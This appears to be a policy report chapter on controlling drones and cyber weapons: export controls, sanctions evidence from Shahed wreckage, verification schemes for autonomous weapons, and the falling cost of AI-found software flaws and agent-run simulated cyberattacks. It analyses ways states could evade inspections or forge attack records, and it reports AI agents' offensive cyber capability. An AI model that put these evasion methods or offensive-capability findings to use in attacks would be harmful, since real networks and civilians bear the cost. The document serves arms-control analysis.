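The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, including some intrusion software. Its munitions list covers drones of any size, weight or range if they are "specially designed or modified for military use". An FPV drone sold with a warhead meets this description. A separate entry covers small missiles.

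A hobby quadcopter does not meet the description until somebody arms it. Hayes points out that this often happens just before the attack, or even at the launch site, long after the drone has crossed a border. A workshop can also import civilian parts and supply the explosive, the only military part, itself.

Participating governments make their own export decisions, and the arrangement does not limit what they build for themselves. Altmann and Suter think large stocks held by its members and by advanced countries outside it are probably more destabilising than the exports it restricts. Some non-members, such as Oman and the United Arab Emirates, have still based their own control lists on the arrangement's list.

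### Sanctions on Shahed-type production

Russia makes more Shahed-type drones than it did before sanctions tightened, but it buys more of the parts from China. The best evidence of where the parts come from is wreckage. Hayes reports that investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, documented nearly 2,000 components from 20 of these drones between 2022 and 2024. They identified the brand of more than 1,400 components, and all but 15 of those came from companies based in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran.

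Most of the parts were ordinary electronics. American-owned brands accounted for 48 per cent of the components in Iranian drones. The brand does not show who sold a part to Russia, because companies often have chips made abroad and some of the parts were counterfeit. Investigators found no evidence that the manufacturers had sold directly to Russia after the 2022 invasion. Parts were usually diverted later in the supply chain, and hundreds of supply chains led back to a few large distributors.

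Those distributors are a better target for enforcement than the manufacturers. The United States and its allies publish a Common High Priority List of 50 customs categories to show exporters which goods Russian arms makers want. The list covers more than 90 per cent of the components in a sample from Shahed-type drones and two kinds of missile, but companies outside the participating countries also make many of the listed goods.

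Chinese suppliers have filled much of the gap. After Russia began making Shaheds itself, China became the main outside supplier of important parts such as engines and navigation systems, Frontelligence reports in *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*. A 2023 Ukrainian study of 174 foreign parts from three drone models found that 69 per cent came from American companies, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two-thirds of foreign components in drones used in attacks on Ukraine* (2023).

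Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in May 2026 that the Chinese share of parts in Russia's Shahed drones was still growing and the Western share shrinking, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026). He also said that Dutch parts had almost disappeared from newer models, which he called "direct proof" that work with partners was succeeding, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones* (2026). Their near-disappearance suggests that one country can close off its own exports. But Russia replaced the Dutch parts with Chinese and Taiwanese ones, and the wreckage still contained American and European parts made in 2025, as Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones* reports.

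Meanwhile, output rose and the price appears to have fallen. Hayes cites an estimate that the Yelabuga factory made at least 4,700 drones between January and August 2024, or about 590 a month. The reported peak is 5,500 a month, more than nine times that rate. The estimated price has fallen by roughly two-thirds since 2023, although the 2023 figure may include Iran's profit as well as the production cost.

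Russia also kept improving the design. Investigators found German transistors in the jet-powered Geran-5, which Ukraine examined in January 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *German-Made Chips Power Russian Shahed Drones, Investigation Finds*.

Sanctions may still have slowed production, because intermediaries charge for the risk they take and engineers have to test each replacement part. Nobody knows how many drones Russia would have built without sanctions, but any slowdown was too small to prevent a ninefold increase.

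Hayes suggests making exporters apply for a licence for any item, listed or not, if they have reason to suspect that it will go into a prohibited weapon. This would cover the cheap electronics that existing lists miss. It would not apply to companies in countries that refuse to adopt it, which Hayes calls a growing problem.

### China's controls on drone parts

China is the one country that could cut off many of these parts by itself. It has restricted exports of drones and their components for military use in Ukraine and Russia since 2023, according to Nordsint's *Gone fishing* (2026), a joint investigation with the news site The Insider. On 19 October 2026 its commerce ministry announced revised rules, which took effect on 18 November. They cover, among other things:

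- autopilots specially designed for drones;
- drones that can fly beyond the pilot's sight for three hours or more;
- drones that can do so for 30 minutes to three hours and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour, though exporters can use a simpler procedure for these;
- aircraft engines with a continuous power above 16 kilowatts, and small jet engines;
- radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than 10 of the regulated drones.

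These thresholds come from *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The engine rule could matter a great deal because the piston engine in a Shahed produces about 37 kilowatts. If China strictly enforced the rule against military buyers, Russia would have to find or build thousands of engines a month.

China's export rule on electric motors affects FPV drones less than large cargo drones. It covers motors that run on at least 48 volts, produce at least 3 kilowatts and turn at up to 3,000 revolutions a minute, according to Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026). Large cargo drones use motors like these, while FPV motors usually run on a lower voltage and spin several times faster. The rule on autopilots could affect far more FPV makers if customs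 officers apply it to ordinary flight controllers.

The new rules are too recent to have measurable effects, but the earlier ones have hurt Ukrainian buyers. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, describes prices tripling overnight and production lines stopping for lack of parts that cost pennies. CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* also reports that some parts tripled in price and that Ukrainian factories were producing well below their potential.

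These accounts are consistent with the low price of a finished drone. If a part makes up 5 per cent of the price, tripling its cost adds only 10 per cent to the total. The restrictions made production slower and more expensive than it might have been, but Ukraine's estimated output of FPV drones still more than doubled between 2025 and 2026.

Ukrainian manufacturers bought through intermediaries in Europe, who charged more. Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine's last drone supply route* reported that China had started to block resale through NATO countries, but Militarnyi wrote in October 2026 that some goods were still arriving through Poland and the Czech Republic.

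American buyers have been affected too. China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024 after the company won a contract from Taiwan's government, as RFE/RL reports, and Tollast says Chinese suppliers held back its batteries.

Russia has had an easier time buying from China. Tollast reports that direct shipments of Chinese drones to Russia in one six-month period were worth $14.5 million, 72 times as much as Ukraine's direct purchases. Nordsint's investigators posed as a Russian customer and told Chinese manufacturers that the parts were for military use, and several companies were still willing to sell. This may reflect poor enforcement as much as government policy, but either way a control meant to apply to both sides has hurt Ukraine more than Russia.

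The more China uses these controls, the more its influence will probably weaken, because buyers will have more reason to pay for other sources. An Australian company already makes motors that meet American rules, and Ukraine assembles many of its own flight controllers, though often with chips that may come from China. Tollast expects a full alternative supply chain to take years to build.

### Armed groups, criminals and commercial drones

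Armed groups can turn a commercial quadcopter into a bomber by adding a simple release mechanism. Ginn mentions drug smugglers who use drones on the borders of India and Iran, and Mexican gangs that use them for reconnaissance and to carry contraband. Governments can make these uses harder when a drone is sold, while it is flying and after an attack.

**Registration.** The United States and the European Union require owners to register most drones that weigh 250 grams or more. The United States also requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifying signal. These rules help police find careless owners, and a drone flying near an airport or prison without a signal attracts suspicion. But a gang can evade the rules by buying a used drone, giving a false name or building a drone without the transmitter.

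**Seller checks.** Shops could ask who will use a large order and report suspicious orders. A Ukrainian brigade's monthly supply of FPV drones contains about 10,000 motors, while a hobbyist building one drone needs four. A duty to report orders of more than 100 motors would reveal military-scale buyers. It would miss a gang that wanted ten drones, which would need only 40 motors and could split the order between several shops. Hayes adds that companies selling small quantities of cheap parts have little incentive to check buyers thoroughly, because the checks can cost more than the sale is worth. Governments would have to make the checks very simple or the penalties for skipping them high.

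**Built-in flight limits.** Manufacturers can program drones not to take off near airports or other sensitive places. DJI blocked flights over much of Iraq and Syria in 2017, while Islamic State was using the company's quadcopters, but users could defeat such limits with altered software. In January 2025 DJI replaced its compulsory no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. Flight limits stop careless pilots and the least skilled criminals but do little against home-built FPV drones, which often run open-source flight software that anyone can edit.

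**Tracing.** A rifle has a serial number on its receiver, the central part, which usually isn't replaced. Ginn notes that a drone has no equivalent part, since its owner can replace the frame, flight controller, radio and software one at a time. He proposes combining serial numbers with software records and purchase histories, and making it a crime to remove or alter a drone's digital identifiers.

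Tracing can work when parts carry usable markings. Conflict Armament Research linked a Japanese component in a Shahed that fell in Ukraine to a batch sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017. UN investigators had found the same model of component in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. Ukraine has given partner governments hundreds of serial numbers from Russian weapons, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026). But many cheap components have no individual number, and their makers lose track of them after the first sale.

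None of these measures would stop a capable group from making a simple armed drone. Altmann and Suter argue that restricting states would still limit how advanced other groups' weapons become, because armed groups could get much more sophisticated weapons from states than they could make themselves. They are replying to people who conclude that limits on states are pointless because terrorists and criminals will build their own drones anyway.

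The Italian prosecutor's warning about mafia groups supports this argument, because those groups were reportedly buying military drones, not designing their own. The argument is strongest for weapons that need a well-funded laboratory, such as insect-sized drones or reliable armed swarms. It is weaker for FPV drones, since anyone can already buy the parts and find instructions. Targeting software falls in between, because a small group might struggle to write and test it but could equip every suitable drone it owned with one copy leaked from an army.

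## Checking compliance for drones and autonomous weapons

A government can enforce export controls on its own companies, but to verify a treaty it has to examine a rival's armed forces. Verification means gathering evidence and judging whether a party is keeping an agreement. With drones and autonomous weapons, an inspector may have to check how many a state has, what they can do, or how its forces used them. Each requires different evidence, and all three are harder to check when the weapons are small, expendable and easy to modify with new software.

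### Numbers, capabilities and use

Counting is difficult because small drones fit almost anywhere and seldom last long. Five hundred boxed FPV drones would fill a large van, and an army might fly all of them before the inspectors came back. Output also changes quickly. Powers reports that Ukraine's procurement agency has contracted for 5.5 times as many drones this year as in the same period of 2025. At the delivery growth rate described earlier, a six-month-old figure would be only about half the current rate. If a treaty limits only autonomous drones, an army can also change the count by updating the drones' software.

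Capabilities are harder still to check. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell some missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. AI systems have no equivalent, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Inspectors could take drones apart, but Alwardt warns that such detailed work would soon become unfeasible for large numbers of weapons. Examining 8 million FPV drones a year, at one hour each, would take about 4,400 full-time inspectors.

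Inspecting a sample would be much cheaper. If 1 per cent of the drones in a stock ran banned software, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those drones 95 per cent of the time. But an army can reload software once the inspectors have left. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) therefore consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option. They do expect states to struggle to hide the large-scale development and testing that effective autonomous weapons require.

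Some governments may not know what their own weapons can do. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) points out that African states that buy AI-enabled weapons rely on the supplier's claims about how the systems identify targets. Such a government could unknowingly make an inaccurate declaration to a treaty body.

When an FPV drone explodes, it often destroys much of the evidence of how an army used it, and the side under attack usually controls whatever remains. Investigators cannot safely assume that another drone of the same model would behave the same way, because the attacker may have updated the software since.

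### Random inspections

Suppose, as an illustration, that a state has 2,000 workshops, depots and barracks that could hold drones, and that 20 of them hide illegal stock. Inspectors choose sites at random and always find the stock if they visit the right place. If *N* is the number of sites, *h* the number that hide stock and *n* the number of inspections, then

*chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ʰ*

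If a state hides stocks at 20 sites, 50 inspections have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 300 inspections have about a 96 per cent chance. These chances fall sharply if the state uses fewer sites.

| Sites hiding stock | 50 inspections | 300 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 96% |
| 5 | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 15% |

The cheating state decides which row applies. Ten thousand boxed FPV drones take up about 300 cubic metres and would fit in one small warehouse. If the state kept them all there, it would have an 85 per cent chance of escaping 300 random inspections, but it would lose the whole stock if inspectors found the warehouse.

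Inspectors may also visit the right site and miss the drones. If there are 20 illegal sites, 300 inspections succeed 96 per cent of the time when inspectors miss nothing at the sites they visit, but 79 per cent when they miss half of the hidden stocks there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. This point concerns data centres and chip factories, which are much harder to move than a few pallets of drones.

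Good intelligence can replace many of these visits. Suppose satellite images and informants narrow the search to 200 sites, which include only ten of the 20 hidden stocks. Fifty random inspections within that group would find at least one stock about 95 per cent of the time, almost as often as 300 inspections across the whole country. A treaty body would therefore benefit from a right to demand access to particular sites, which it would need anyway to search a barn that the state had left off its list. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows similar challenge inspections, but no party has ever used them.

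### How fast a state could replace a hidden stock

An undetected stockpile matters less if the state could rapidly produce or deploy the restricted weapons after leaving or breaking the agreement, which is known as breakout. A state that can openly build 10,000 drones in a day gains little by hiding 10,000 in advance.

*Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine was expected to make 6 to 7 million FPV drones this year, or at least 500,000 a month. A Ukrainian intelligence estimate in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* puts Russia's monthly output at about 4,000 jet-powered attack drones and 2,000 propeller-driven Geran-2s. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) gives a current average of 300 a day for Ukraine's long-range drones.

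| Drone | Output a month | Time to make 10,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV, Ukraine | 500,000–580,000 | 12–15 hours | Zakharchenko |
| Long-range attack, Russia | About 6,000 | 50 days | NV |
| Long-range, Ukraine | About 9,000 | 33 days | Militarnyi |
| Long-range, Ukraine (plan) | About 30,000 | 10 days | Militarnyi |

These are wartime rates. If a treaty closed production lines, the times would be longer, because factories would have to hire workers and order parts before restarting.

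A hidden stock of 10,000 FPV drones would not be a militarily significant violation between two countries that can produce them as fast as Ukraine. The 100-brigade army in the earlier example would use it up in little more than a day. The same stock would matter more to a slower producer. The American programme described earlier averages about 14,000 small attack drones a month, so 10,000 would be three weeks' supply.

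To gain a month's advantage over a producer like Ukraine, a state would have to hide at least 500,000 FPV drones, which would fill nearly 190 large lorries. Inspectors could therefore ignore small caches and concentrate on large warehouses.

A violation as large as a hidden stock of 10,000 long-range drones could change the outcome of a conflict, particularly if it came as a surprise. Russia launched 6,421 drones at Ukraine in November 2026, at most 707 of them in one attack, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). Ukraine brought down about 82 per cent of the month's total. A stock of 10,000 would supply 14 attacks as large as the biggest of that month. If Russia launched all 10,000 within a few nights, Ukraine could run out of interceptors, and a larger share might get through.

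In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that routine inspections and national intelligence should reveal any cheating large enough to be a serious strategic threat. This is plausible for FPV drones, because a threatening stockpile would be bulky, but less plausible for software, which has no physical bulk to detect.

### Sealed records of each attack

Because inspectors cannot rule out autonomous software in advance, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards. Their method uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. The system works in six steps:

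1. The control station records the video and other data that the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps the part of this record that covers the moments before the attack and the command itself.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to everyone, stores a hash of the record and the time of the command.
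4. The station sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired and a hash of the weapon's own data. The command must come before the shot.
5. A treaty body collects the hashes during inspections and checks that the boxes work.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the treaty body asks the state for the original record and calculates its hash again. A match shows that nobody has changed the record since the glass box stored its hash.

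Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, says the treaty body could also choose attacks at random, and control stations could send their hashes remotely. The treaty body would ask for the original data only when it no longer affected the fighting, perhaps after some months but probably not much more than a year.

Storage would not be an obstacle. Two standard 32-byte hashes and two time stamps take about 80 bytes, so the treaty body could keep the entries for 8 million attacks in 640 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The state would need more space for the originals. One minute of video at 2 megabits a second takes 15 megabytes, and 8 million such clips would fill six 20-terabyte hard drives.

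The scheme is weakest against attacks that nobody records. A matching hash shows that a record is intact, but an army could fly some drones without glass boxes and keep them off the register. Investigators would then have to look for a record that matches the damage. At 8 million attacks a year, or about 15 every minute, the list would contain several entries for almost any moment. The treaty body would have to request all of those records and check whether any showed the target that was hit. Adding a rough location to each entry would narrow the search, but it would also reveal where units were operating.

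Large-scale cheating would still be risky. If an army made 10,000 unrecorded autonomous attacks and investigators properly examined one in every 1,000, they could expect to find about ten. An army that made only a few such attacks might well escape notice.

States could also stage the records. An operator could approve every target the software proposed without judging any of them, and the video would still show a hand on the controls each time. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment, but a recording cannot show whether they used that information. A state could also prepare false video and hash it at the moment of the attack, since the hash reveals only later changes. The video would have to match the weapon's own data, which is difficult but possible when one state controls both. A treaty body could look for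 unlikely patterns, such as one operator approving 40 targets in a minute. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

The trade-off between transparency and security also applies to these records. The state keeps the originals until the treaty body asks for them, but in a war that lasts for years, a recording from last winter may still show an enemy how well a camera sees at night. Anyone who stole the treaty body's database could use the time stamps to see how often each control station attacked. Gubrud and Altmann expect that a thief would get only gibberish, which is true of the hashes but not of the time stamps. A state could protect itself by sending the entries in late, but the delay would give it more time to forge a record before anyone else held the hash.

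Lost radio links can leave gaps in an honest army's records too. For weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann suggests that the weapon send its data to the control station beforehand and that the station calculate both hashes. Jamming can interrupt this just before the strike. If the link fails just after a pilot has marked a truck 500 metres away, the station will have no record of the last 20 seconds of the flight. If the drone locks on to something else in that time, the record will still show a lawful choice of target. An army could also blame jamming for missing records that it never made.

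Negotiators could reduce the problem by requiring a drone to receive a code from the control station's glass box before arming its warhead. A drone that lost its link before the pilot chose a target could not attack. The final seconds would remain unobserved, and inspectors would still have to trust that nobody had removed the rule from the software.

### The price of a recorder

Altmann considers the cost of these additions negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. This may not hold for the cheapest drones. If a recorder cost $50, a hypothetical price, it would add 10 per cent to the cost of a $500 drone but only 0.14 per cent to that of a $35,000 one. Fitting recorders to 10,000 of the $500 drones would cost $500,000, enough to buy 1,000 more of them.

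If each $500 drone had to carry a $50 recorder, an army with a fixed budget would have to buy about 9 per cent fewer drones, and could reasonably object. It could avoid most of the cost by putting the recorder in the ground control station instead. If one station launches 500 drones during its life, the recorder adds ten cents to the cost of each.

But if the recorder is on the ground, inspectors don't get an independent log from the weapon, which is one of the few ways to check whether a record was staged. Negotiators might accept that loss for FPV drones, but for $35,000 drones the saving is too small to justify it.

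### Evidence from wreckage and behaviour

Investigators can learn something even without the attacker's cooperation. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues that arms control for autonomous weapons should focus on what happens in combat, because building a simple one takes only basic programming skills.

The best physical clue that a drone chose its own target is that it has no means of receiving commands, since nobody could have steered it at the end of its flight. This is not proof, because a drone can also fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch.

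A drone's chips are more useful for ruling out autonomy than for confirming it. Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, but the presence of one proves little, because terminal guidance can use the same chip. The absence of a specialised chip will probably become weaker evidence as ordinary processors improve.

Flight logs, images and video recovered from a drone's wreck can show where it went and what its cameras recorded. They might show, for example, that it left its planned route to follow a vehicle. But armies can encrypt this data or program the drone to destroy it. Investigators also lack reference copies of the software in military drones, which they have for many commercial ones. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics* notes that custom-built and heavily modified drones add to the difficulty.

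Reaction speed can be a clue when there is no wreckage. If drones repeatedly turn towards vehicles within a tenth of a second of the vehicles appearing, software is almost certainly steering them. But a permitted tracking system could react just as fast, so observers would also need to know whether a pilot had already marked the vehicle. An army could hide autonomous attacks by programming a two-second delay, during which a drone flying at 25 metres a second would travel only 50 metres.

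A large number of drones in the air may also suggest autonomy, although drones flying preprogrammed routes can look similar. Kallenborn therefore suggests watching whether the drones adapt to events, and Altmann would look for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than operators could plausibly control. Neither sign would rule out that a person chose the targets.

Ukrainian investigators used such evidence after a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people. They concluded that it had been flying autonomously, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times. The group of about six drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. Some failed to explode, so their Nvidia Jetson Orin computers survived. Officials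 said the data on them was unencrypted and included terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack.

Together, these findings make a strong case that Russia is testing drones that pick their own targets. The case about the fatal drone is weaker because Ukraine supplied the evidence and the newspaper's article did not show that drone's wreckage. A treaty body would need to collect and seal the wreckage itself, or let observers from both sides watch the examination.

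Even complete evidence might not settle whether Russia had broken a rule on human control. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where its software was supposed to find a propane tank. Russia could argue that people chose the target and the software chose only the point to hit. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye has said it reads the latest CCW text as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised. It gave navigation and self-protection as examples, but another government could try to extend the same reading to software that selects a propane tank to hit.

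The case partly supports Gubrud and Altmann's view that tests are hard to hide. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukrainians had found similar wreckage before the fatal attack. But those drones came down in Ukrainian territory, and tests on a Russian range would have left Ukrainians no wreckage to examine.

### Factories and purchase records

Inspectors could count drones as they leave the factory, before an army disperses them. This would work best for long-range drones. Russia concentrates production at its Yelabuga site, and according to NV, the country makes about 10,000 long-range drones a month in total, including decoys and reconnaissance models. Even if they all came from one site, inspectors would have to count only about 330 a day.

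They would also have to tell attack drones from decoys, which make up much of the remaining 4,000. A state could declare an attack drone as a decoy and fit the warhead somewhere else. Counting every long-range drone would prevent this, but it would use up a state's allowance on decoys that carry no explosives.

FPV production is too dispersed for the same approach, since 160 Ukrainian companies making 500,000 drones a month would average only about 3,100 each. Container-sized factories could create the same problem for long-range drones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors could be ready to monitor military factories for especially powerful weapons within two to four years, but it expects political resistance and loss of privacy to be large obstacles.

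Purchase records provide a cross-check on what inspectors count. The chemical weapons inspectorate already audits trade and facility records, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. For drones, inspectors could compare the parts a state bought with the drones it declared:

*possible undeclared drones = (parts bought − parts accounted for) ÷ parts per drone*

Building half a million FPV drones a month takes 2 million motors. A 1 per cent error in the records would leave 20,000 motors unaccounted for, enough for 5,000 drones. A state could therefore hide 10,000 drones in two months, though they would hardly matter at this rate of production. A Geran needs only one engine, so the same error in a monthly output of 6,000 would leave 60 engines unaccounted for, and hiding 10,000 Gerans would take almost 14 years.

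Both calculations assume that the state records all its purchases. For common parts, the records may end with the first reseller. Nvidia recognised its computer in photographs from Zaporizhzhia, but said it did not sell the device in Russia and could not track each unit after its sale. The Insider reports that a unit found in a Russian cruise missile dated from March 2025, long after sweeping export restrictions had begun. As with the sanctions investigations, markings on a part can show who made it and when, but not how it reached the weapon.

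Alwardt suggests limiting key components when whole weapons are too hard to classify. Purchase records are suitable for checking these limits if the component has few other uses. A Geran's engine has fewer other uses than a small computer, which any robotics company might buy.

### Which limits the methods can support

The evidence that inspectors can realistically collect would support some limits much better than others.

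| Limit | Most useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on FPV drones | Inspections of large depots; motor purchases | Reveals only very large violations |
| Ceiling on long-range attack drones | Counts at factory gates; engine purchases | Fails if production spreads to many small sites |
| Ban on possessing autonomous weapons | Intelligence about large-scale testing | A state can install the software later |
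| Human decision behind every attack | Sealed records, checked against wreckage | Unrecorded attacks, staged approvals and lost links |
| Ban on launching many drones together | Radar and video | Shows numbers better than coordination |
| Ban on attacking certain sites | Wreckage and video | The attacker may deny responsibility or claim a mistake |

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check than most of the other proposals, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries already had armed uncrewed aircraft by 2024. Inspectors would also have a harder time with hobby quadcopters that soldiers arm just before launch.

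States could try sealed records before they agree on any ban. Altmann proposes that a trusted intermediary hold hashes of the recordings, so that a government accused of an autonomous attack could prove its recording authentic. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in major military actions might be a good place to start. If the two governments could agree on what counts as major, each would have to record a few approvals by senior officers instead of millions of drone flights.

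## Limits on cyber operations and tools

Cyber tools are harder for inspectors to find than drones because a tool is a file that fits on a memory stick. The same tool may be useless against one network but able to cut off the power on another. Partly for these reasons, Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons among the technologies hardest to control. Governments have instead tried to restrict what attackers hit, who can buy their tools and how long software flaws stay secret.

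### What a cyberattack costs

An attacker pays to get into each target's network and stay there unnoticed. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit cost the same whether the tool reaches one target or a thousand, but the attacker has to pay for both again once defenders discover the tool:

*cost per target = (finding the flaw + writing the exploit) ÷ targets reached before discovery + access + upkeep*

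Suppose a cyber tool costs $400,000 to develop, plus $30,000 per target for access and upkeep. If the attacker reaches 40 targets before defenders discover the tool, the total cost is $40,000 per target. If they discover it after two, the cost is $230,000 per target. If AI cuts the development cost by 90 per cent, early discovery raises the cost per target only from $31,000 to $50,000. Exposing an attacker's tools is one of the few penalties defenders can impose by themselves, and cheaper development makes it much weaker.

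Exploits take a lot of work to develop, which has also protected obscure software. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers concentrate on widely used systems because an exploit takes about as much work for a rare program as for a common one. AI agents could make it worthwhile to attack rare and poorly maintained programs, including some that run infrastructure.

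Working exploits for well-defended products are still expensive. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker that offered $5–7 million in 2024 for a way into an iPhone and up to $3 million for one into the Chrome browser. Buyers at these prices want a tool that works reliably, avoids detection and belongs to nobody else.

A cyber tool can remain useful after it is discovered, because many owners are slow to patch their machines. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count of 884 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in 2025. In about 71 per cent of cases, the exploitation began after the day the flaw became public.

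### What AI agents pay

Finding a software flaw can now cost less than a meal. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) tested four AI agents on ten tasks, each based on a real flaw in an open-source program. The agents received the source code and a starting point but no description of the flaw, and had two hours to produce an input that crashed the program. Each agent tried every task once without any cost-saving method and once with each of four such methods, for a total of 200 runs.

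Running the ten tasks cost between $8.58 and $58.22, including failed attempts. The cheapest set of runs solved all ten, at about 86 cents per solved task, while the most expensive solved two, at about $29 each. Both used the same AI model, so the difference came from the software around it or from luck, which can't be ruled out because each combination of model and software ran only once. Causing a crash shows only that a flaw exists, and most of the work of building a weapon comes later.

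Larger searches cost more but cover software that experts have already examined for years. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview model about 1,000 times in one search for under $20,000 and reported several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate a cost of at most $417–833 per finding, if "several dozen" means 24 to 48. The run that found one of the flaws cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

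People then have to check the results, which can cost more than the search:

*cost per confirmed flaw = (search + checking) ÷ flaws confirmed*

The makers of the Firefox browser received 112 reports from another Anthropic model and confirmed 22 as security flaws. Pesoli and colleagues assume that a search for flaws like this one costs $5,000–20,000 and that experts spend half an hour to two hours on each report, at $100–250 an hour. On those assumptions, each confirmed flaw costs about $480 to $3,450.

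Anthropic also spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to write Firefox exploits. Two crude exploits worked, but only in a test version without some of the browser's defences. The average cost was about $2,000 per working exploit. The top broker price for a Chrome exploit is 1,500 times as much, though the two products are hardly comparable.

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on two complete attacks, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on simulated industrial controls. AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 with different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no extra skill from the operator.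 In separate AISI tests, agents solved about 8 per cent of the cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, so 100 million tokens cost between $500 and $2,500 before discounts. One version of Mythos finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At 100 million tokens per attempt, a success rate of three in ten would put the average cost of a completed attack at about $1,700 to $8,300 at Opus prices, though Mythos is priced separately. Finishing a simulation is weaker evidence of whether an agent could stay hidden in a real network for months.

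### Why a ceiling has no clear unit

The drafters of a treaty that limited each state to 100 cyber weapons would have to decide whether to count flaws, exploits or the chains of exploits that many attacks require. If an attack has three stages and a state knows four different flaws for each stage, it has 12 flaws but 64 possible chains. A routine software update that fixes one of those flaws leaves 48 chains, and the state may not notice the loss for weeks.

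An attacker may not need an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 22 per cent of breaches began with stolen or misused passwords and 20 per cent with software flaws. A cap on exploits would encourage states to put more effort into password theft, bribery and deception.

Inspecting a cyber arsenal would destroy much of it, because an exploit loses most of its value once a rival knows which flaw it uses. An inspector can look at a missile without making it less dangerous. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspecting state's gain from what it learns would be close to the full value of the weapon.

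A state could give inspectors a hash of each cyber tool, as in the sealed records proposed for drone attacks. The hash would prove that a file existed on a certain date without revealing the software flaw that the tool exploits. But inspectors could not tell from the hash whether the file was a weapon, and they would have no way to find any tools the state left out.

### Off-limits targets

In July 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or stop it from serving the public. They should also not interfere with computer emergency response teams or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyberattacks. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to follow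 the norms.

The same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with this attack and with releasing NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled modems across Europe and cut the remote link to about 5,800 German wind turbines. Russia denies responsibility for these attacks.

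Other countries' compliance is also in doubt. In 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility for an attack that damaged an Iranian steelworks. Israeli media linked the group to Israel, which has not confirmed the link. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered energy, water and transport networks in the United States, probably so they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denies this. Even if the agencies are right, the hackers may not have broken the norm on infrastructure, which prohibits damage but not access.

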